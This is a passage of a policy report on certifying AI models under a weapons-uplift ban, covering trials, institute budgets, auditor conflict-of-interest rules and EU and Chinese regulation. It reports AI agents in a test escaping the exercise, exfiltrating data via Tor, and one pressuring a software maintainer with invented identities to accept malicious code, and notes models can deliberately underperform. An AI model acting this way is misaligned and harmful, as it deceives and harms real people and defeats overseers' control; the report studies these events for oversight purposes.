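The trial still seems to be the best laboratory evidence available. The September review relies on it, and no laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, though Active Site intends to repeat the study. Meanwhile, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on a general index of AI capability in November, scoring higher than an earlier trend would have predicted.

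METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to interpret the quick tests that developers can run on every model. Suppose Norland tries this. Its January trial finds 2 points of uplift from a model that scores 60 on the institute's question set, and its July trial finds 6 points from a model that scores 75. In September a new model scores 70. A straight line between the two trial results gives an estimate of 4.7 points, so Norland certifies the model. But each trial result has a margin of error of several points, and the new model might be unusually good at explaining things to beginners, which the question set wouldn't measure.

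This is probably still the best method available for models that developers keep on their own servers, because the developers can tighten the safeguards if the next trial gives a worrying result. METR accepts that the method does not work for releases that nobody can reverse. For an open-weight model, Norland would need either the trial before release or a much lower limit on the quick tests.

### What the institutes have published

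A foreign government couldn't check a certificate against the Trends Report. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, but AISI wrote it to show trends, not to compare particular models or developers. It covers models released up to October 2025. AISI doesn't seem to have published a later edition, although it has updated its hacking results.

AISI also has evidence of how much of a model's ability testers can miss. In one experiment, its staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave a model for hacking tasks, and the model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

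AISI confirmed that models can also deliberately underperform when told to, and that this is harder to detect when someone has trained the model to imitate a weaker one. During its tests, it found no model underperforming on purpose without being told to. On that evidence, a certifier would have more reason to worry about a dishonest developer than about a model that underperforms unprompted.

The American DualChem benchmark measures knowledge of chemistry, much as AISI's question sets do. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models don't help a foreign government judge American ones. The results of nuclear tests of AI models depend on classified material.

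### Money, staff and a 30-day window

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about $10 million. Britain's October 2026 budget added £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give the wider biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access.

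| Body | Money | Staff and other resources |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff; priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab (planned) | £100 million, from a £165 million biosecurity programme | The programme gets up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic |
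| US CAISI | About $10 million a year | Weapons experts from other agencies |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, including lawyers and economists |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million, announced in 2022 for the university centre that later took on the role | University researchers |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | Government staff and outside researchers |

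These figures aren't directly comparable, because the EU office enforces a law and Singapore's money also paid for other research. The Straits Times reports that the British lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* adds that it will help develop medicines and vaccines and work on preventing misuse. Testing therefore won't be its main job, but it could still employ biologists whom AISI can borrow.

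National certification would strain even the larger budgets. If the United States had to certify 24 models a year, four from each of six developers, CAISI's whole budget would come to about $417,000 per model, and five trials like Hong's would use nearly all of that. AISI has more money, but it studied only about 15 systems a year, or 30 in two years, and its research on them covered subjects such as emotional dependence and political persuasion as well as weapons.

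A 30-day window would be long enough for question sets, expert probing and agent tests, but not for a laboratory trial, since the volunteers' sessions in Hong's trial alone took eight weeks. If testers received 24 models a year and spent 30 days on each, they would be testing two models at a time on average.

An institute would probably run out of specialists before it ran out of money. Suppose a hypothetical country, Norland, has three chemists who can recognise a workable route to a nerve agent, each available for 220 days a year. Testing 24 models at 20 chemist-days each would take 480 of the 660 days available. Retesting each model once after a major update would double the demand to 960 days, so Norland would need two more chemists.

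AISI already uses AI models to grade answers, and it checks how well they grade. Automated grading makes question sets cheap to rerun after every model update, which could be the best use of a small institute's budget. It does little to reduce the cost of the expert judgment and laboratory work needed to show whether a high score indicates real weapons uplift.

### Containing the models under test

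A certifier also has to make sure its own tests don't hurt anyone. On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' hacking filters and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

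In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another person suspected the code and opened it only inside an isolated system. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The test was partly at fault, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke out of the exercise in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI isn't sure when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

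Outside experts disagreed about how badly AISI had done. Scientific American reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher, saying that nobody should test without monitoring. Martin's argument is stronger for a certifier, because although AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

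AISI now plans to monitor tests as they happen, restrict internet access unless staff can justify it, and check that tasks are solvable. A certifier would need all of these controls before receiving its first reduced-safeguard version. It would also need similar controls for biology, where an agent with a bank card and an internet connection might order real materials. These precautions make tests less accurate, because an agent cut off from the internet may do worse than one a criminal runs at home. They also take time. After the alert, AISI stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. A certifier that had to do the same on day 20 of a 30-day review would probably miss its deadline.

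AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. A foreign government would have good reason to want the ban to require the same, since the person an escaped agent tries to deceive may well live in another country.

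## Testers who help build the safeguards they assess

AISI's plan to have METR review its July accident is sensible, because people tend to judge their own work leniently. The same bias affects a certifier that finds a flaw in a developer's safeguards, helps fix it, and then decides whether the repaired model complies with the ban. AISI and CAISI already find such flaws and help fix them. Auditors have had much longer to think about the problem of assessing work they helped with.

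### What auditors may not do

Auditors call the problem a self-review threat. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes the profession's global code of ethics. Its *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) defines the threat as the risk that a firm won't properly evaluate its own people's earlier work when its audit relies on that work. An accountant who valued a client's factory at £50 million in March is unlikely to decide, when auditing the accounts in December, that it was worth £30 million, even if the accountant is honest and earns nothing extra from a favourable audit.

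Before a firm sells another service to a company it audits, it has to check for a self-review threat. The threat exists if both the results of the service will affect the accounts or the controls behind them, and the audit team will evaluate or rely on judgments the firm made while providing the service. For most clients, the firm may then respond with safeguards, such as using separate staff or bringing in a reviewer who had no part in the work. For "public interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, IESBA considers no safeguard good enough and forbids the service.

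American law on auditors became stricter after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans auditors from selling an audit client eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. The ban appears in the US Code's *Audit requirements* (2019), which also lets the audit regulator add to the list. Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee. The partner in charge of the audit must hand it over to another partner after five years.

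A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is much like a company's financial controls, so an institute that designed one and then certified it would be doing what both sets of rules forbid. But IESBA allows auditors, even at a listed company, to advise on problems they find during the audit, including weak internal controls, as long as they don't take over management's decisions. An institute could therefore report a flaw in a filter and recommend a fix without breaking IESBA's code.

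### What AISI and CAISI did for OpenAI and Anthropic

Both developers described their work with the institutes on 12 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse that May. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with reduced safeguards, and let it see the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. AISI looked for ways past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again. The teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August.

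AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement of its rules and the training of its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards were "substantially strengthened" and that, by the end, finding a general way past them took sophisticated techniques and would probably have got a real attacker banned. That may well be right, but AISI had spent three months helping to improve the safeguards it was judging.

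CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

Anthropic let the US and UK institutes test several versions of its classifiers, the filters that look for attempts to get dangerous help, before and after release. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found a range of weaknesses, one of which led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them. The institutes kept receiving newer versions, so they could check earlier repairs, though Anthropic doesn't give their final assessment. Anthropic also credits them with advice on what evidence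 it needed to support its view of the risks. Giving such advice is riskier for a certifier than reporting a weakness, because it would later be assessing an argument it had helped to write.

The institutes deliberately took on the work of helping developers improve their safeguards. In 2024 NIST announced that the American institute would give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the work two purposes, informing governments and helping developers strengthen their systems. The institute says elsewhere that its access lets it support developers' "safety-related decisions", which an auditor could also do, provided the developers made the decisions themselves.

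### One repair and the judgments that follow

Suppose Norland's institute puts 200 dangerous chemistry questions to a model in March, and 40 get past the filter. The institute notices that the filter reads each message separately and advises the developer to add a second filter that reads the whole conversation, which the developer does. In April the institute has to decide whether to certify the model, and its earlier advice biases some of its judgments much more than others.

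| Judgment | Self-review bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do with its safeguards off | None | The institute's advice didn't change what the model knows |
| How many of the original 200 questions still get through | Very little | Testers only have to count refusals, and another team can repeat the count |
| Whether a borderline answer is dangerous | Some | A grader who wants the repair to work may be lenient |
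| Whether testers have searched hard enough for new holes | Strong | Nothing tells them when to stop, and they may try only the attacks they had in mind when they gave the advice |
| Whether another developer's different design is good enough | Some, probably against the other developer | Testers may treat their own recommendation as the standard |
| Whether to withdraw the certificate if someone beats the filter in June | Strong | The institute would be admitting that its own advice had failed |

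The decision to stop searching probably matters most. Let *h* be the chance that the new filter has a serious hole, *d* the chance that a day's testing finds the hole if there is one, and *n* the number of days. If the testers find nothing, the chance that a hole remains is

$$P(\text{hole} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{h(1-d)^n}{h(1-d)^n + (1-h)}$$

In an invented example, the chance *h* that a safeguard has a hole before testing is 20%. If outsiders have a 15% chance each day of finding an existing hole, and they find none in ten days, the chance that there is one falls to about 5%. If the advisers are no better at finding holes and stop after five days because they trust their design, the remaining chance is 10%. But they know the design, so their daily chance might be 25%, and five days would then leave slightly under 6%. Their knowledge nearly makes up for their overconfidence.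 Outsiders who had the advisers' notes, and the same 25% daily chance, would leave only about 1.4% after ten days. This suggests that an independent tester should know as much as possible about the earlier work.

### Staff who move between institutes and developers

A self-review threat can also arise when a person changes jobs. Someone who built a filter at OpenAI and later assessed it for AISI would be reviewing their own work, even if AISI had never advised on the filter.

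People often move between government and AI companies because few have the necessary skills. The AI Security Institute's listed staff include Jade Leung, a vice-chair who led OpenAI's governance team, and a research director who came from Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Matt Clifford, once the Prime Minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026).

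Paul Christiano's case is the most awkward. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making models behave as intended) from 2017 to 2021, and later became CAISI's head of AI safety. In September, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees safety at the company. The foundation described him as still working at CAISI. American law generally bars federal employees from official work that affects the finances of an organisation on whose board they sit, so he would need a waiver to take part in CAISI's tests of OpenAI's models. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

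Britain has published detailed conflict-of-interest rules for one person, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who held shares in Anthropic when he became the first chair of what is now AISI. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he sold those shares at a price fixed as of June 2023, when he took the job, so he did not gain from any later rise in their value. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and to keep what he learned as chair from his other businesses. These are good rules on money and confidentiality, but they don't cover self-review. The department's *Registers of interest in DSIT* cover only board members and people appointed directly by ministers. A foreign government could therefore look up the chair's interests, but apparently not those of the scientist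 who graded a model's answers.

In the United States, a conflict of interest became a political matter. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, four days after he became CAISI's director. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) only that the department had decided to "move in a different direction". His past employment was a real conflict, but a published rule could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic's models for a year or two while CAISI kept his expertise.

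Sarbanes-Oxley has a harsher rule for auditors who move to a client. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. If the ban copied this rule, Norland's only institute might have to stop certifying a developer for a year because one tester had left to run the developer's safeguards. Waiting periods for individual testers, along with a permanent bar on assessing safeguards they personally designed, would do less damage.

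### Who gets the £200 million in credits

AISI doesn't receive the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain in October 2026, although they look like a more obvious conflict because AISI tests both companies' models. The credits go to the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent non-profit, according to the government text reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists AISI's extra £120 million separately, as government investment.

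OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind biodefence programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits pay for use of the companies' own models, so they cost the companies less than the same amount in cash, and the lab can't spend them on a rival's model. The announcement doesn't give an expiry date or specify whether a company can withdraw its offer.

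A gift of model access is reasonable because testing models won't be the lab's main job. The gift would become a problem if AISI borrowed the lab's biologists to judge whether an OpenAI or Anthropic model broke the ban. With the credits counted at face value, the two companies would supply up to two-thirds of the lab's £300 million in announced support, and a ruling against a model might take away a tool the biologists used every day. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory already connects AISI and the lab, since it helps AISI with tests and belongs to the same biosecurity initiative as the lab. The government could reduce the risk by publishing the contracts and keeping anyone who depends on the credits out of certification.

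### Why a certifier should still report holes at once

Suppose testers find a hole in a released model's safeguards on day 5 of a 30-day assessment, and the developer needs two days to repair it. If the testers warn the developer immediately, the hole stays open for two more days, but if they wait for the verdict, it stays open for 27. A certifier that withheld the warning to protect its independence would therefore put the public at risk for an extra 25 days.

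Long cooperation also seems to uncover more weaknesses than a single evaluation. Anthropic argues that it lets outside teams discover more complex ones, and OpenAI makes much the same claim. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but NIST (2025) also credits CAISI's research and evaluations with concrete security improvements. These benefits don't require the people who helped with a repair to make the final judgment on it.

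### Who should make the final check

The easiest remedy is to use separate teams. AISI has enough staff to keep the people who advise on a repair from certifying it. But both teams would work for the same director, who would have to announce any failure of the institute's own advice. IESBA doesn't accept separate teams as a remedy for auditors of listed companies, and a certificate meant to convince a rival government needs at least as strict a rule. Norland has only three chemists who can judge nerve-agent answers, so it would also struggle to staff two teams.

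An assessment by a second institute would be more convincing. AISI and CAISI both helped improve Anthropic's classifiers, so neither could assess them as an outsider, although they otherwise seem natural partners. Other countries, including Canada, Japan and France, have institutes, but these have had less access. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. The parties to a ban would therefore have to keep one institute out of the work of improving safeguards and require developers to give it access for the final test. That institute should try its own ideas before reading the advisers' notes, so that the notes don't narrow its search.

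Publication would help others notice the bias, though it wouldn't remove it. In 2025 both institutes mostly referred readers to the companies' accounts of the joint work, so the developers chose what to reveal. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools it had and how they checked their results. A certifier should also disclose who advised on the safeguards and whether the same people ran the final test.

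The accountants' exception is better than a complete ban on advice, which would best protect the verdict but would also slow repairs the most. Testers could tell a developer that 40 questions got through because the filter ignored earlier messages, and suggest that the filter read those messages too. But they couldn't write the new filter, choose its settings or advise that it was ready to launch. Testers could easily overstep these limits in weekly meetings between engineers, so the institute should keep a record of its advice and share the record with whoever makes the final check.

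Independent testers are hardest to find for nuclear weapons safeguards. The National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic develop its nuclear filter, and Anthropic hopes that other developers will build similar ones with the agency. If they do, the American agency that knows the most about warheads will have helped with many of the safeguards it is best qualified to judge. An uninvolved expert would probably have to come from another nuclear power. Britain is the obvious choice, because a 1958 agreement allows it to share weapon design information with the United States, but China might not consider a British opinion independent of an American one.

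## The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose models

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The EU AI Office can demand access to many models, and the European Commission, which it is part of, can fine a developer that refuses. The Office is therefore the best available case for judging whether legal powers fix the weaknesses of voluntary testing. Its powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task, took effect only on 2 August 2026, so its record is short. But the text of the law settles part of the question.

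### Which models the strictest rules cover

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the same threshold that ControlAI proposes for its training licence. The Commission can also designate an equally capable model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

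Designation could matter for weapons because a small model trained heavily on virology might help an attacker more than a much larger one. But a model that can do little except design proteins may not count as general-purpose, in which case none of these rules would apply to it.

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect their models, and the computers they run on, against attackers.

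Weapons uplift is clearly among the systemic risks the AI Act covers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that developers must address. But Article 55 doesn't limit how much uplift a model may give. The Act also defines a systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, so it is unclear how much weight the Act gives to a model that helps someone attack a city in Brazil. A weapons-uplift ban would count that help as a breach wherever the victims lived.

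### From a question to a recall

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives novices 2 points of uplift in chemistry, based on a trial with 30 volunteers, and the AI Office doubts the result because the trial was so small. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and the developer "shall supply" it.

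The Office can evaluate a model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" mean that the Office needn't wait for an alert, so it could probably justify evaluating every leading model for CBRN risk. But it has no duty to do so, whereas a certifier would have to examine every model on its list.

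*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out what access the Commission can compel. This includes source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see which questions the testers ask.

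These rights are stronger than any that AISI or CAISI has. The regulation forbids technical constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, and a model's refusals probably count, though the text doesn't mention reduced-safeguard versions. If the developer's staff already use a version without refusals, the Commission could ask for it. If no such version exists, testers with the weights could try to make one.

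The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any shared owners, staff or resources. The developer can object to an expert who isn't independent. These rules address some of the private evaluators' conflicts of interest, but could further shrink the small pool of pathogen experts.

Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled. The article doesn't require an evaluation for these harsher measures, although a company would surely go to court over a recall without one.

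Article 93 has an odd gap. It lets the Commission order developers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but it doesn't mention Article 55. If a developer had tested its model badly for weapons uplift, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk before it could order any fixes. It could still fine the developer for the bad testing.

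The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The current text applies this ceiling to every offence, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the €15 million ceiling would be 30% of turnover.

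Fines of this size could keep large developers candid. In the earlier example of a developer that hides a nerve-agent prompt, the fine had to exceed £110 million to deter this when the chance of discovery was 20%. A ceiling of 3% of turnover allows such a fine for any company with a turnover above about £3.7 billion. The fines do less to keep a dangerous model off the market, because a developer might expect to earn more from the model than it would lose in fines.

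In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission stop a model from reaching the market without first opening formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This is the closest any of these bodies comes to having the power to halt a launch, but the Commission would have to know enough about the model in time to use it.

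### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain how to carry out a good risk assessment. Independent experts filled in the details in a voluntary code, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires developers to always assess four risks: CBRN threats, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

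The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each developer to write a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers. The developer explains which tiers it considers acceptable and what protections it will add as a model reaches higher ones. It runs a full assessment before release, and if the risk is too high, it adds protections and assesses the model again. The developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of completing it.

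The developer sets the threshold for acceptable risk and judges whether its own model meets it. Suppose a model gives 9 points of uplift. This might be unacceptable under one developer's framework, while another's might allow up to 12 points as long as the company monitors its users. The Office could tell the second developer that its framework falls short of the state of the art, but it couldn't point to a numerical limit in the code that the developer had exceeded. Samwald and colleagues also note that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

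Signatories must use independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions described in the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are a problem for weapons risks. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of uplift. Qualified evaluators are scarcest for nuclear and biological weapons, so developers could most easily claim the second exception where outside evaluation is most valuable.

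The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the chapter relevant to this report. Meta is not on the list, nor are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Christoph notes that these companies can expect more requests for information.

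### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but some must have been sent earlier, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them.

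One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and would be useful to a certifier. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, so it would be of little use.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which makes it less obvious that they were binding. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request when the Office is supervising finished AI products, although it risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. Article 91 contains no such exception for developers of general-purpose models, so the requests to them appear binding despite the title.

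The Commission toughened its language in September, after news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission wouldn't discuss which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. A certifier would have to say which models its certificates cover, because other governments couldn't check them otherwise.

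On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, how many had happened in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The legal duty to report incidents therefore depends on how well developers monitor their own systems.

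By 9 November, 11 weeks after its first requests, the Office was still analysing the answers. Virkkunen described a formal investigation only as a possibility. By early December, the Office had apparently not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine. This is at most weak evidence that the Office is reluctant to use its powers. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others soon after it gained powers over large online platforms, but didn't fine any of them in the first year. A certifier under a weapons-uplift ban would have to work much faster, because a dangerous model can cause harm within weeks.

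The break-ins also exposed a dispute about whether the Act covers models still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act applied to the incidents, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped from its test and affected the EU market. The official's reading would not cover a model that stayed inside the company and gave a dishonest employee a recipe for a nerve agent.

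The Office's powers probably wouldn't have solved AISI's problem in September either, because Mythos 5.1 wasn't on the EU market.

### What the Office could honestly certify

The Act does more for some of the claims in Norland's invented certificate than for others.

| Claim in the certificate | What EU law provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The list of models is complete | Developers must notify the Commission of systemic-risk models | Models that stay in-house, and AI systems used only for defence or national security |
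| The threshold is the agreed one | Each developer sets and justifies its own | A common limit on uplift |
| The tests found what the model can do | Access to weights, code and whatever employees can use | A duty on the Office to test each model |
| The safeguards hold | Developers must reduce risks, and the Commission can demand more after an evaluation | A required level of resistance to attack |
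| The verdict is up to date | Signatories monitor their models after release and review their frameworks at least once a year | An expiry date |
| The state will report failure | Developers report serious incidents to the Office | A duty to tell other parties to a ban |

A finding by the Office that a developer had complied with Article 55 would mean that the company had managed its risks properly, not that its model gave less than 5 points of uplift. A developer could break the Act with a model that gave 4 points if it kept poor records, or comply with one that gave 9 if it documented everything and added reasonable protections. If states agreed on a ban, the EU could fix this fairly easily by writing the limit into its own law and making the Office test for it. The Office's existing rights of access would be very useful for that testing.

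Expertise would take longer to build. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts to help the Office assess systemic risks, and the tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, listed CBRN first among the subjects. The contractors' tasks would include organising workshops on how an AI model could lead to harm. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put the total value of the six contracts at €9 million. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The value of the CBRN contract and the name of its winner don't appear to be public. If the money were split equally, the CBRN contract would be worth €1.5 million, roughly the cost of one laboratory trial like Hong's.

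Hiring outside experts is sensible for an office that can't keep a virologist busy all year. But a foreign government judging the Office's verdict on a pathogen would first want to know who had advised it. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office may also give biological weapons lower priority for now. Virkkunen has said that the risks are now mainly in cybersecurity, with biological weapons a more serious danger for the future, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

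For nuclear weapons, the Office would depend on France, the only EU member that has them. French scientists couldn't show their answer key to colleagues from the other 26 member states.

The Office would also do badly on much of the independence checklist drawn from nuclear law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, not as an agency with its own legal identity. *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. The Commission would therefore decide on any recall or fine, and its members also want Europe to have a strong AI industry. Even the Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, has a brief that covers AI innovation and adoption as well as model testing.

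The Commission could also end up reviewing commitments it had accepted. Under Article 93, a developer can offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. If the developer had promised a filter, for example, and it later failed, the Commission would have to admit that it had closed the case too early.

The Commission, however, answers to 27 countries, which is an advantage over a national certifier. It has one member from each country, and EU law forbids them to take instructions from their governments. If all 27 voted on whether to withdraw a French model, a French government that wanted to save it would need at least 13 commissioners from other countries not to support the withdrawal. Norland's minister would have to pressure only one director. But large countries have more influence in Brussels than their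 votes suggest, and dividing power among 27 countries would not remove a shared wish to see European companies succeed.

The Commission already plays a similar role in nuclear safeguards. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, its inspectors check civilian nuclear material across the EU to make sure nobody diverts it from its declared use. Governments outside the EU didn't consider those inspections sufficient, so the IAEA also inspects, using Euratom's accounts but drawing its own conclusions.

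## China's filing and security assessment regime

Since 2023 China has required most public chatbots to pass an official check before launch, which neither the EU nor the United States routinely does. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can therefore make developers submit their chatbots for review and can refuse approval, two powers that a certifier needs. But the check mostly covers what chatbots tell people about politics and society, and the current test standard doesn't mention weapons.

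### How a chatbot gets approved

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators apply this to ordinary chatbots. Chinese law calls the process filing, but for a company that wants to launch a chatbot it works much like licensing.

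In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the first detailed rules for the assessment, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes them as the benchmark for the assessment that Article 17 requires. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, translated as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the main numbers from TC260-003 and adds detail on how to check them. The "T" in its name marks it as a recommended standard, so it is formally optional, but its introduction lists filing as one of its uses, and a company that ignored it would probably have to explain why.

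Under the 2025 standard, a company preparing to launch a text chatbot would go through roughly these steps.

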